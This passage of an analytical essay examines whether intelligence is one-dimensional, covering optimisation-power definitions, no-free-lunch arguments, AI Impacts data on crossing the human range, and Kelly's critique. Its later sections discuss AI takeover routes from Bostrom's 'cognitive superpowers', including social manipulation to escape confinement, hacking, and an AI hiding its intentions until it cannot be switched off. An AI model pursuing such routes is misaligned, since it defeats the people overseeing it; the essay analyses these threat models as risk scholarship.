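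An agent's total optimisation power across two domains depends on how it trades one off against the other, so we can't simply add up the bits from each. If an agent achieves a one-in-eight result in one domain (3 bits) and a one-in-four result in another (2 bits), the chance of doing both by luck is one in 32, or 5 bits. But to measure optimisation power, we count every outcome that the agent would like at least as much, including some that are worse in one domain and better in the other. Suppose an agent wants high numbers on a red die and a blue die, and gets a five on each. Each five is in the top third of results, which makes about 1.58 bits per die, or 3.17 in total. If the agent cares about the sum of the dice, 6 of the 36 possible rolls are at least as good, which makes 2.58 bits. If it cares mainly about the red die and uses the blue one only to break ties, 8 rolls are at least as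 good, which makes 2.17 bits.

This suggests that we could get a single number by treating the whole world as one domain and letting each agent's own preferences decide the trade-offs, so that no outsider would have to choose weights for the domains. We would still need a measure over all possible futures, though, and the score would depend heavily on the agent's situation. A billionaire can bring about improbable things that an equally clever pauper can't. A commenter on the first post complained that optimisation power wasn't yet distinct from "wealth and power". Yudkowsky replied that he would deal with this in the next day's post, which introduces the word "efficient".

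### Dividing by resources

According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the second post says that we need to divide optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that went into designing the system, to get intelligence. Without a correction like this, natural selection would look extremely intelligent, since it produced eyes and wings. Yudkowsky replies that human engineers would have produced far better designs given the same 3.85 billion years and as many experiments.

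The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and suggested instead describing how a system's output on a particular task depends on its various inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky largely accepts the criticism. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, division gives them equal scores, but he thinks the second mind is probably better designed. It is also unclear what to divide by, since a mind uses memory and information as well as computing operations. Adding these up at market prices would make the answer depend on how clever the market is. Yudkowsky calls the division "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter rather than a usable formula.

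One of Yudkowsky's criteria for a good definition is that it should be quantitative, in the way that aircraft designers can calculate how much lift a plane needs and how close it is to getting off the ground. But he concludes that he has only an ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and he says that he "might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences". In a partial ordering, some pairs of minds are incomparable. A mind that does more with little memory and another that does more with a lot of memory could easily be such a pair. So in 2008 Yudkowsky was prepared to accept that some minds can't be ranked against each other, and his denial in the 2025 supplement that intelligence is a scalar therefore looks less like a retreat under criticism.

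Unlike him, Legg and Hutter don't count efficient use of resources as part of intelligence. They think efficiency is worth pursuing, but say that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain. The two views can rank the same systems in opposite orders. If one system gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 60 bits from three trillion, the second has more optimisation power, but the first gets more bits per operation. A reader who sees "more intelligent" in a risk argument may need to know which measure the writer means.

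MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, by Luke Muehlhauser (2013), combines the two approaches without settling the matter. It borrows the idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, calls this optimisation power, and divides it by the resources used to get Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation. Muehlhauser says the definition is imprecise but argues that precision usually comes late in research. For instance, engineers made great progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on exactly what would count as one.

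According to a footnote, a more precise version would need a standard distribution of preferences, a standard distribution of environments, and a penalty for using resources. Muehlhauser suggests weighting both distributions toward our own concerns, because we care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can do in our solar system than inside a black hole. He doesn't give any numbers. The MIRI definition therefore describes a broad profile of abilities, with only some advice on how to turn it into an index.

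### Can anyone choose the weights without being arbitrary?

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to count against any measure of general ability. Roughly, it says that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem gets the same weight. For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings, and each pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. Every prediction rule therefore gets exactly four strings right, whether it guesses that the second digit will repeat or that it will change.

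Legg and Hutter report that some critics reject universal intelligence for this reason, and correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because their formula weights environments unequally. If we give 000 and 111 a weight of 0.3 each and divide the remaining 0.4 equally among the other six strings, the rule "repeat the last digit" scores about 0.73 and the rule "switch" scores about 0.27. But if we give the large weights to 010 and 101 instead, the scores swap. Unequal weights avoid the theorem only by favouring some agents, so we still need a reason to prefer one set of weights. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure, and took it as a reason to look for something less abstract.

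A better reply is that our world has patterns an agent can learn, while most possible environments have none. Dropped objects fall day after day, for example, and an agent that expects patterns to continue will usually do better than one that expects them to break. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he says the no-free-lunch theorems show that cognition is impossible in a "maxentropy universe", meaning a completely disordered one. We don't live in such a universe, so an agent can be better or worse at dealing with ours.

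This reply shows that some weightings are bad, but it doesn't identify a good one. *The Subtle Structure of the Everyday Physical World* (2008) calls the choice of how to average over goals and environments the "subtle question" for definitions of this kind. The choice is difficult partly because different environments reward different skills, as a trading floor and a coral reef do. Goals are a larger difficulty. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment includes a rule for rewards, and physics determines whether a vase breaks when pushed off a table but not whether a broken vase is worth 1 or 0. We could try counting the goals that living things actually have, but Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

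Simplicity is the other obvious candidate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the formula. Someone who accepts the razor still has to choose a language for measuring simplicity, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much can depend on that choice.

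No weighting proposed so far seems to be uniquely correct for intelligence in general, but some are better than others. One that emphasises scientific research, for example, is a reasonable guide to whether a machine could replace scientists. A weighting that depends almost entirely on a bizarre environment that punishes a particular first move is a poor guide to anything. The reasons for choosing a weighting come from the question somebody is asking, as Muehlhauser suggests in his footnote.

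### A scale, or breadth with the weights left open?

One could read these definitions as assuming that minds lie on a scale, which the technical work tries to calibrate. One could also read them as defining intelligence as success across many kinds of task, without specifying how much each kind counts.

These writers were looking for a single axis, and their wording often suggests a scale. Legg and Hutter say their measure runs from trivial learning algorithms "right up to super intelligent agents". MIRI approvingly quotes the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition to cover a range from insects to Einstein and from thermostats to the most sophisticated possible computer. Yudkowsky's comparison with aerodynamic lift makes sense only if he hoped to find a quantity.

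Yudkowsky's definition gives at most a partial ordering, by his own account, and MIRI's gives no overall ranking until someone specifies what its footnote leaves open. Only Legg and Hutter's formula ranks all agents, which it does by weighting each agent's performance in different environments and adding up the results. Any set of weights would produce a ranking, so the formula is no evidence that minds already had an order. Legg and Hutter don't need to assume that they did, only that the weights are reasonable, which is a weaker assumption. In their discussion of human intelligence tests, they call how to weight performance in different areas a "fundamental" problem.

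This makes their formula a good example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to. Model X might be the formula with one reference machine, and Model Y the same formula with another. Leike and Hutter's proofs go further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument by showing that the two models can give the same agent nearly opposite scores. But the proofs are also weaker in one way, because they use deliberately implausible machines, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that Model Y would be about as plausible as Model X.

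A risk writer can accept all of this and keep the informal definition. With it, we can say that one agent is more intelligent than another when it does better in every environment that matters for some question, or when it comes out ahead on every weighting of environments that seems reasonable for that question. We can't say how much more intelligent it is, or rank every pair of agents. If the question is whether people could keep control of an AI system, the environments that matter most are those in which people are trying to keep control and the system has some reason to resist. A system that did better than people in those environments would be dangerous even if it scored badly in the other environments that Legg and Hutter count.

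## What do the ladder and the space of possible minds each assert?

Many readers of AI risk arguments have seen one of two pictures. The ladder puts animals, ordinary people, geniuses and machines on a single line of rising intelligence. The space of possible minds is a map of every mind that could exist, with humans in a small region. Critics of the single axis usually have the ladder in mind, and a defender might point to the space to show that the same writers think about minds in many dimensions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom use both pictures, for different purposes.

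### A map of minds

Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, published the paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984. According to the news site Mind Matters (2022), he wanted to account for human, animal and artificial minds as "behaving systems". He thought that there were many divisions, rather than one major boundary between things with minds and things without, so the space is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy".

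Yudkowsky uses a similar map as a warning in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a book chapter he had drafted by August 2006. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) asks us to imagine all humans inside a tiny circle in one corner. A slightly larger circle around it contains all biological life, and the rest of the map is for other minds. He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

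He draws the human circle so small because of an argument from genetics. Suppose an organ needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. A gene that helps only in combination with the other nine would hardly ever be useful, so complex machinery can evolve only if nearly every member of a species shares it. People differ in temperament and talent, but they have the same basic brain. AI systems don't interbreed, so nothing similar forces their designs to be alike.

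Yudkowsky concludes that we shouldn't predict what a machine will do by imagining ourselves in its place. He mentions old science-fiction magazines whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the artist. He also describes a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still thought about it much as if it were a person.

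*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) opens with the same picture and much the same warning. Bostrom places human minds in a "small and fairly tight cluster". The personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem far apart, he says, only because we are used to comparing people with other people. Their brains would look nearly identical side by side. But an AI might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky needs to rank minds to make this point, since it concerns what a mind wants and how it works.

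### A very long ladder

Later in his chapter, Yudkowsky uses the ladder to argue that people underestimate the power of intelligence. He thinks the word "intelligence" makes people picture Einstein when they should picture the human species, so they imagine a superintelligence that is very good at chess and mathematics but no match for a gun or a lot of money. Yudkowsky replies that guns and money themselves depend on human intelligence. He says the entire range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

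This is a claim about distances, and a ranking alone could not support it. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about the general factor in human test scores, which he says comes from "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

But Yudkowsky also stresses how many kinds of ability people have, pointing out that social skills, musical talent and rationality are all in the brain along with "book smarts". He considers replacing Einstein with Otto von Bismarck, the nineteenth-century statesman, as the model of a great intellect, and calls this the mirror image of the same mistake. His sentence about the dot names both men. So there are at least two ways up from the village idiot, one to scientific genius and one to political genius, and he thinks both are short compared with the climb from the amoeba.

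His conclusion about power doesn't depend on those distances. He could reach it by listing things people can do and mice can't, such as leaving footprints on the Moon, and adding that a machine might gain abilities we lack.

### Many dimensions and one height

The space of possible minds does not answer critics of the single axis, because minds could differ in thousands of respects and still each have a single level of intelligence. Similarly, the points in a landscape vary along two horizontal dimensions, but each has one altitude. Legg and Hutter's formula gives any agent one number, however strange its design.

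Bostrom's 2012 paper describes a space of possible minds and also gives each mind a level of intelligence. He imagines the space on the first page, and on the third he presents a graph whose points are possible agents, with intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes. The graph requires every mind to have a level of intelligence, though he treats that level as rough. He explains intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which sounds like several skills, and he remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also combines the two pictures. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) says that he loves Sloman's idea, and soon afterwards he asks about something with "a sufficiently high level of intelligence".

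Sloman's discontinuities and the number of possible minds don't rule out a height either. A landscape with cliffs still has altitudes. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and proves that there are infinitely many, but we can list software by length and then alphabetically, so even this infinite collection has a total order, though a useless one.

The space also differs from what critics have in mind because its dimensions are ways of building a mind and things that it might want, while theirs are abilities. Two systems could have the same ability profile despite very different designs, or very different profiles despite similar designs. Bostrom's endnote about ability profiles is a much better reply to the critics than his map of minds.

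Still, a writer who uses the space of possible minds clearly doesn't think that minds differ only in how intelligent they are. If that were the only difference, a machine as intelligent as Einstein would be just like him. In the space of possible minds, it could be as intelligent as Einstein but think very differently. It is therefore a mistake to accuse Yudkowsky or Bostrom of picturing a superintelligence as a very clever human, even if both also believe in a single scale of intelligence.

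### From short distances to fast progress

The ladder matters more when writers use it to predict how fast AI will improve. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence". He says the jump would look sharp because people think of the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale, when they are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general". "Minds-in-general" is his term for the minds in the space of possible minds, so here he puts those minds on a scale. Bostrom makes the same point with a figure that shows the village idiot and Einstein close together.

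Suppose a mouse is at 20 on this scale, the village idiot at 98 and Einstein at 100, and the best AI system gains two points a year. It would take 39 years to get from the mouse to the village idiot, and one more year to reach Einstein. To people watching, the system would go from seeming hopeless to seeming a genius within a year, although it had been improving at a constant pace.

Now suppose the village idiot is at 60, which leaves the order unchanged. At two points a year, the machine takes 20 years to reach him and another 20 to reach Einstein. The forecast depends on the spacing and on the assumption that AI advances at a steady rate on our chosen scale. To predict dates, we need distances that measure how much work it takes to get from one point to the next.

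Neither picture provides such distances. Two minds are close together on the map if they have similar designs, and close together on the ladder if they have similar abilities. In either case, an engineer could find it very hard to get from one mind to the other. Bostrom acknowledges part of the difficulty in a footnote to his comparison of Arendt and Hill, where he says that differences that look small can be "functionally profound".

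Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a critic, objects to the prediction in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accepts that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse, and calls this "true and important". But he denies that AI must therefore progress from the level of an average person to Einstein's far more quickly than it progressed from a mouse's level to a person's. One reason he gives is that we know less about the thinking that made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking everyone shares, because such exceptional thinking is much rarer.

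Davis also says that we have no useful measure, or even definition, of intelligence across animals, so it is odd that he readily accepts the comparison with the mouse. He may only mean that people can obviously do far more than mice can, a claim that doesn't require a measure. In that case, "tiny" is too vague to calculate a date from.

I think Davis is right to reject the inference, but his reason is weaker than it looks. Engineers can build a machine that beats a human expert without understanding the expert. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player of the board game Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a later version, trained only by playing against itself, won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

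*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) gives a better reason. In its analogy, a yard is full of rocket cars that look almost the same, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone who has just built a car that goes two miles an hour, about as fast as the slowest of them, might wrongly expect to catch up with the fastest soon. The home-made car lacks nearly everything that makes a rocket car fast, and supplying it could take two centuries, whereas a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which would take an afternoon to fix.

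The cleverest people may have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the size of that variation depends on how often new mutations appear and how quickly natural selection removes them. We would see the same variation whether the human design was easy or nearly impossible to improve, so we can infer very little from it about how fast engineers will make progress. Grace acknowledges that we could draw a stronger conclusion if we knew more about where the variation comes from.

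A commenter asked whether computers might also improve quite quickly within a single design. Grace replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, so it would be strange to have a good design but only broken examples of it. This reply is less convincing for neural networks, because a developer can train much the same design again with more data and computing power. We would need evidence to tell how quickly that would take a system through the human range.

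### How long AI took to cross the human range

In some cases, we can measure how many years AI took to cross the range of human ability without deciding how far apart a mouse and Einstein are. AI Impacts (2020), the research project for which Grace wrote both of these pieces, published short studies of how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best or best-trained people. The studies also estimate how long AI took to reach beginner level after the first attempt.

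| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years | Before 1987–2017 |
| English draughts | About 4 years | About 38 years | About 1956–1994 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | About 0 years | About 21 years | 1998–2018 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Over 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

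If the ladder were a reliable guide to timing, the first period would be long and the second short. This happened in image recognition but not in any of the four games.

The dates for the games are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph in a book by Hans Moravec, whose sources the project couldn't find. Its end date is 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Elo scale of playing strength and Garry Kasparov was rated 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. Even with 1997 as the end date, the crossing took about four decades, the figure in AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*.

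AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives no firm date for when programs reached beginner level, but even its latest possible date makes the crossing more than 33 years long. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) labels the 2018 level "superhuman", while the summary in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) says only "high professional human level". The starting date is doubtful too, because the computer opponent that came with the game in 1998 had information that a human player wouldn't have. These corrections might take some years off a crossing, but they wouldn't bring any of the board games close to the shorter crossing time for image recognition.

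Chess programs also kept improving after they passed humans. They gained roughly 43 Elo points a year between 1957, when they were rated about 800, and 2006, when they reached 2902. From then until July 2020, when the best program had 3558, they gained about 47 a year. This supports half of Bostrom's image of a train that doesn't stop at Humanville Station. The programs didn't stop at human level, but they took 49 years to cross the range of human ability.

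Image recognition may be an exception because the studies used a narrow human range. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on five people, including the project's own researchers, and they got between 74 and 89 percent right. It based the trained level on the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images and got about 95 percent right. Nobody devotes a lifetime to ImageNet as Kasparov did to chess, so we don't know how well a human champion would have done.

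The ImageNet results also show how much a claim about the pace of progress can depend on the unit. The best programs made errors on 28.2 percent of images in 2010, 15.3 percent in 2012 and 4.5 percent in 2015. Accuracy rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2012 and 3.6 a year from 2012 to 2015, which looks like a slowdown. But the time it took to halve the error rate fell from about 27 months to about 20, which looks like a speedup. The blog post *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin 2017) originally said that progress in image recognition was slowing, but a correction withdrew the claim because gains in accuracy have to shrink as a program approaches 100 percent.

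A benchmark may not capture the whole ability, either. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reported that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real-world applications, even though the models did well on existing datasets. So the three-year crossing happened on one test, and AI may have taken longer to match human vision more generally. It can be hard to measure a crossing at all. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to answer AI Impacts' question for several kinds of task but, mostly for practical reasons, compared the strengths and errors of people and programs instead. For some tasks, researchers had tested programs only against experts, so there is no record of when the programs passed beginners.

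Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile the "common-sense force" of Yudkowsky's argument with the "empirical force" of Grace's data. It first considers Grace's own theory, about harmful mutations. Another possibility is that the argument and the data are about different things. A mouse can't play chess at all, so chess ratings begin roughly where human beginners do and leave out the part of the ladder that Yudkowsky thinks is longest. The gap between mouse and human could be as large as he says, and AI could still take decades to get from a beginner's level to a champion's.

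Someone who expects a fast crossing could also object that these programs were specialised, and that all five crossings had ended by 2018, before general-purpose language models were widely used. A system that improves at many tasks at once might cross the human range much faster than a chess program did. This is a reasonable objection to using the 49 years as a forecast, but it needs evidence about how such systems improve, and a drawing that places Einstein close to the village idiot isn't evidence of that.

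## Can a machine be smarter than humans if intelligence has many dimensions?

Chess ratings make it easy to tell when a program has overtaken people at chess. But Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, doesn't think it makes sense to say that a machine has overtaken people in intelligence as a whole. In an essay published in the online magazine Backchannel on 25 April 2017, and also on The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind the fear that a superhuman AI will take over and proposes an alternative to each.

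| Assumption | Kelly's alternative |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can copy human thinking |
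| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly argues that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but he says we have no scientific evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but other parts of its mind are weaker than ours. Likewise, a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine can store every word on six billion web pages, but we are still better than either at many other things.

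Kelly says most technical people make the mistake of drawing intelligence as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, as a single line that rises from a small animal to a genius, like the volume of a sound. Kelly gives no page number, but this fairly describes the figure on page 70. It is less fair to the book as a whole, because on page 58 Bostrom doubts that even his own three forms of superintelligence have a definite order.

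### The missing premise

Kelly moves from "not a single dimension" to "meaningless" in one sentence. Written out in full, the argument seems to be this:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. If intelligence has many dimensions, minds have no total order, except one that somebody creates by choosing weights.
3. "Smarter than" means something only if minds have a total order.
4. So "smarter than humans" means nothing.

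The squirrel and the calculator support the first two premises. Kelly never states the third, and it is false. If one mind dominates another, we can rank those two even if we can't rank most other pairs.

Kelly's own essay contains a counterexample to his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He lists 26 kinds of mind that we might one day build or meet. The first is like a human mind but answers faster, so it would match us on every dimension of intelligence and exceed us in speed. Another can create "a greater mind", a phrase that should also be meaningless by his argument.

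Perhaps he means only that the phrase is too vague to use until somebody says what the machine is better at. He compares the problem to deciding whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, when we have no good measure of complexity. The complaint is sensible, and some people who worry about AI share it. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* credits the philosopher Kenny Easwaran with observing that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei both avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and prefer to discuss the particular capabilities that concern them. But we can make the phrase precise, and the worry may then turn out to be justified.

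### Comparisons with ballplayers and lamp posts

In his reply for Princeton CITP, Felten grants Kelly's five alternatives but points out that superintelligence could still exist. It needn't resemble our intelligence or be unlimited, because it "only needs to outperform us". He gives the example of major-league center fielders, who are better than he is at every skill the position requires. The example shows that one party can be better than another at something with many dimensions, which is enough to refute the third premise.

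It doesn't show whether any machine will ever compare to us as those players compare to Felten. He leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate abilities. If it is, he expects machines to pass us in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they become smarter than us. He thinks there may be quite a long period when each side is better at some things. During that period, "outperform us" is ambiguous unless someone specifies at what.

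Daniel Reeves prefers a comparison with size in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* He quotes a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Reeves argues that reasoning which rules out large machines must contain a mistake.

He is right about that, but the comparison is less helpful for predicting what AI will be like. A container ship is larger than a person by every measure. But a hundred metres of fishing line is much longer than a person and weighs less than an apple, and it would be odd to insist that one of the two must be larger. AI might come to surpass us in every ability, like the ship, or it might remain like the fishing line, with some abilities far beyond ours and others far below. The parody makes fun of people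 who think a machine that surpasses us in every ability is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one.

### The chimpanzee's better memory

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) agrees with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions. He says that we can't rank all humans in a strict order of intelligence, and that the problem is worse for machines. He argues that Google's search engine and the Go program AlphaGo have so little in common that it makes no sense to call one more intelligent than the other. He also says it is misleading to describe the future as a "one-dimensional IQ race" between humans and machines.

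On page 148, he gives Kelly two answers. One is Felten's, that a machine could exceed us in every relevant dimension. Russell calls this a "rather strong assumption" and says he doesn't need it. His other answer is about chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, then, people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this is cold comfort to the chimpanzees, and to the bonobos, gorillas and other animals whose species survive only because we allow it. (He calls the general worry about more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem", but gorillas appear in this passage only as one item in a list.)

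This reply is better than Felten's because it doesn't require dominance. If trained people matched chimpanzees at remembering digits, the squirrel would work just as well as an example. Kelly might accept that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, since he insists that there is no ladder and cockroaches are as highly evolved as we are. But his essay begins with people asking him whether AI will drive humanity extinct, and this position wouldn't answer them. Chimpanzees would still be at our mercy even if we weren't "smarter", and we could be at a machine's mercy in the same way.

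Russell's example shows that some of our advantages outweighed the chimpanzee's memory, but not which ones. A calculator is better than us at arithmetic, but Russell himself dismisses this as evidence about superhuman AI, because that skill doesn't equip a machine to take over the world. So we need a way to tell which advantages matter.

In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that intelligence is like a fluid that researchers can keep pumping out of the ground. They also concede that more hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, that capabilities can reach plateaus, and that greater intelligence "may not always translate directly into greater power". But they point out that human intelligence also has many limitations and still put us on the Moon. They see no reason for AI's limits to be close to the human range, so they think a gap like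 the one between us and chimpanzees could open between AI and us.

The word "could" is appropriate and is enough to answer Kelly, but the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a much stronger claim. According to the book's page *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, later chapters argue for the rest: that superintelligent machines would pursue ends nobody intended, that they would do better by taking resources we need to survive, and that they could develop their own infrastructure. None of these claims mentions a scale. The page also says that nobody needs a precise definition of intelligence to build it, just as people made fire before they understood it. This is true of building, but prediction is harder, because someone who can light a fire without understanding it still can't say how far it will spread.

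### Can one machine be better at everything?

Kelly also has an argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "smarter". He says engineers have to make trade-offs because they can never optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs tolerably but none very well, and he expects the same of any mind that tries to do everything. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly predicts that AI will likewise exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

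This is a much better objection, although it is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a meaningless claim can't also be unlikely. Kelly allows at the end of the version on The Technium that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence. He also agrees that we should engineer AI systems to have values that match ours. But he thinks a superhuman AI is about as remote a danger as an asteroid strike, and that we should prepare for it without letting it govern our other plans.

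The trade-offs are real, but they may not protect us. A Swiss Army knife drives screws worse than a screwdriver but far better than a fingernail. Similarly, a machine could beat people at everything without beating every specialised machine. It may also be able to use the specialised machines, as a person uses a calculator. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has extended Kelly's argument. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both, interprets them as believing that people could build narrow AI systems to defeat a general one if necessary. That defence would work only if the narrow systems covered whatever the general one tried and somebody coordinated them well.

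The post also points out that, besides thinking, a brain has to save energy, survive infections and fit through a birth canal, and that evolution shaped it partly for getting along in groups. An AI system could give up all of this in exchange for better reasoning. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others, but in people these abilities tend to go together. This suggests that trade-offs haven't been the main limit on human minds, though the abilities may not go together in machines.

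Chilson and Schwitzgebel still expect us to keep some strengths for as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. They may be wrong about that, but they have identified that, without a single scale of intelligence, anyone who claims that a machine is better than us across the board needs evidence for every relevant ability. One lasting weakness would make that claim false. If there were a single scale, one good test could establish that the machine was better than us in general.

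A writer who replaces "higher on the scale" with "better at everything that matters" avoids Kelly's objection but makes a stronger prediction. This seems to be the best point that critics of the single axis have left. Suppose twenty abilities matter, and for each we are 90 percent confident that machines will be better than people by some date. If the abilities always rise together, we can be 90 percent confident that machines will be better at all twenty by then. If they are independent, we can be only about 12 percent confident (0.9 to the twentieth power). The truth is probably somewhere in between, and we would need evidence about how abilities develop in AI systems to know where.

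It may also be a mistake to wait for the prediction to come true. A commenter on Reeves's post doubts that AI will ever match us at everything, because even very skilled systems will keep doing some things that look "incredibly dumb". He adds that a capable system will learn to avoid what it does badly, as people turn on the light in a dark room. He concludes that the danger remains but will look weirder than it does in most stories, where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

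### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what a system would have to be good at to take control of the world, and he lists six "cognitive superpowers".

| Superpower | What the system does very well | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | More intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | Distant goals, despite clever opponents |
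| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Money, computing power, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Influence, services and equipment |

The table lists six superpowers separately and doesn't combine them into an overall score. It leaves out most of what people can do, including looking after children and finding their way around an unfamiliar kitchen. A system could have all six superpowers and still be hopeless at both of these.

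According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system must therefore be compared with humanity as a whole, including its institutions and tools. Suppose a system finds security flaws faster than any human expert. It doesn't have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, with their own software, can repair the flaws as fast as the system finds them.

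A system with all six would be better than the whole of humanity at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If it tried to take control, it is hard to see what would stop it. But assuming that such a system exists is close to assuming the conclusion, and this is also the case that would need the most evidence.

Bostrom thinks one superpower might be enough, because a system could use it to gain the others. One that is superb at AI research could give itself social skills. A superb strategist could arrange for human researchers to improve it. He is less sure whether a system could have only one superpower for long. He says that an engineering AI might be able to design new weapons and do nothing else, but that it might need many other abilities to understand requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

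On page 99, he adds an important condition, which is whether the system has competitors. If it has none, its exact abilities don't matter much once it is past a certain minimum, because it can plan how to acquire whatever it lacks. If it has opponents with conflicting goals, he says, its abilities matter relative to theirs. A machine that is brilliant at AI research but bad at hiding its intentions may eventually be able to teach itself deception, but until then people can notice what it is doing and switch it off. A single superpower is enough only if the system can acquire the others before people react, and that depends on speed and secrecy as well as on the first ability.

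In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worries about an AI that only trades shares, but does it so well that it gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this, and that anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. A third would be more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. The trading AI is unbeatable under rules that people can change. To keep profiting, it would need to stop them from changing the rules, which takes political skills it doesn't have.

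### One superhuman ability and several ordinary ones

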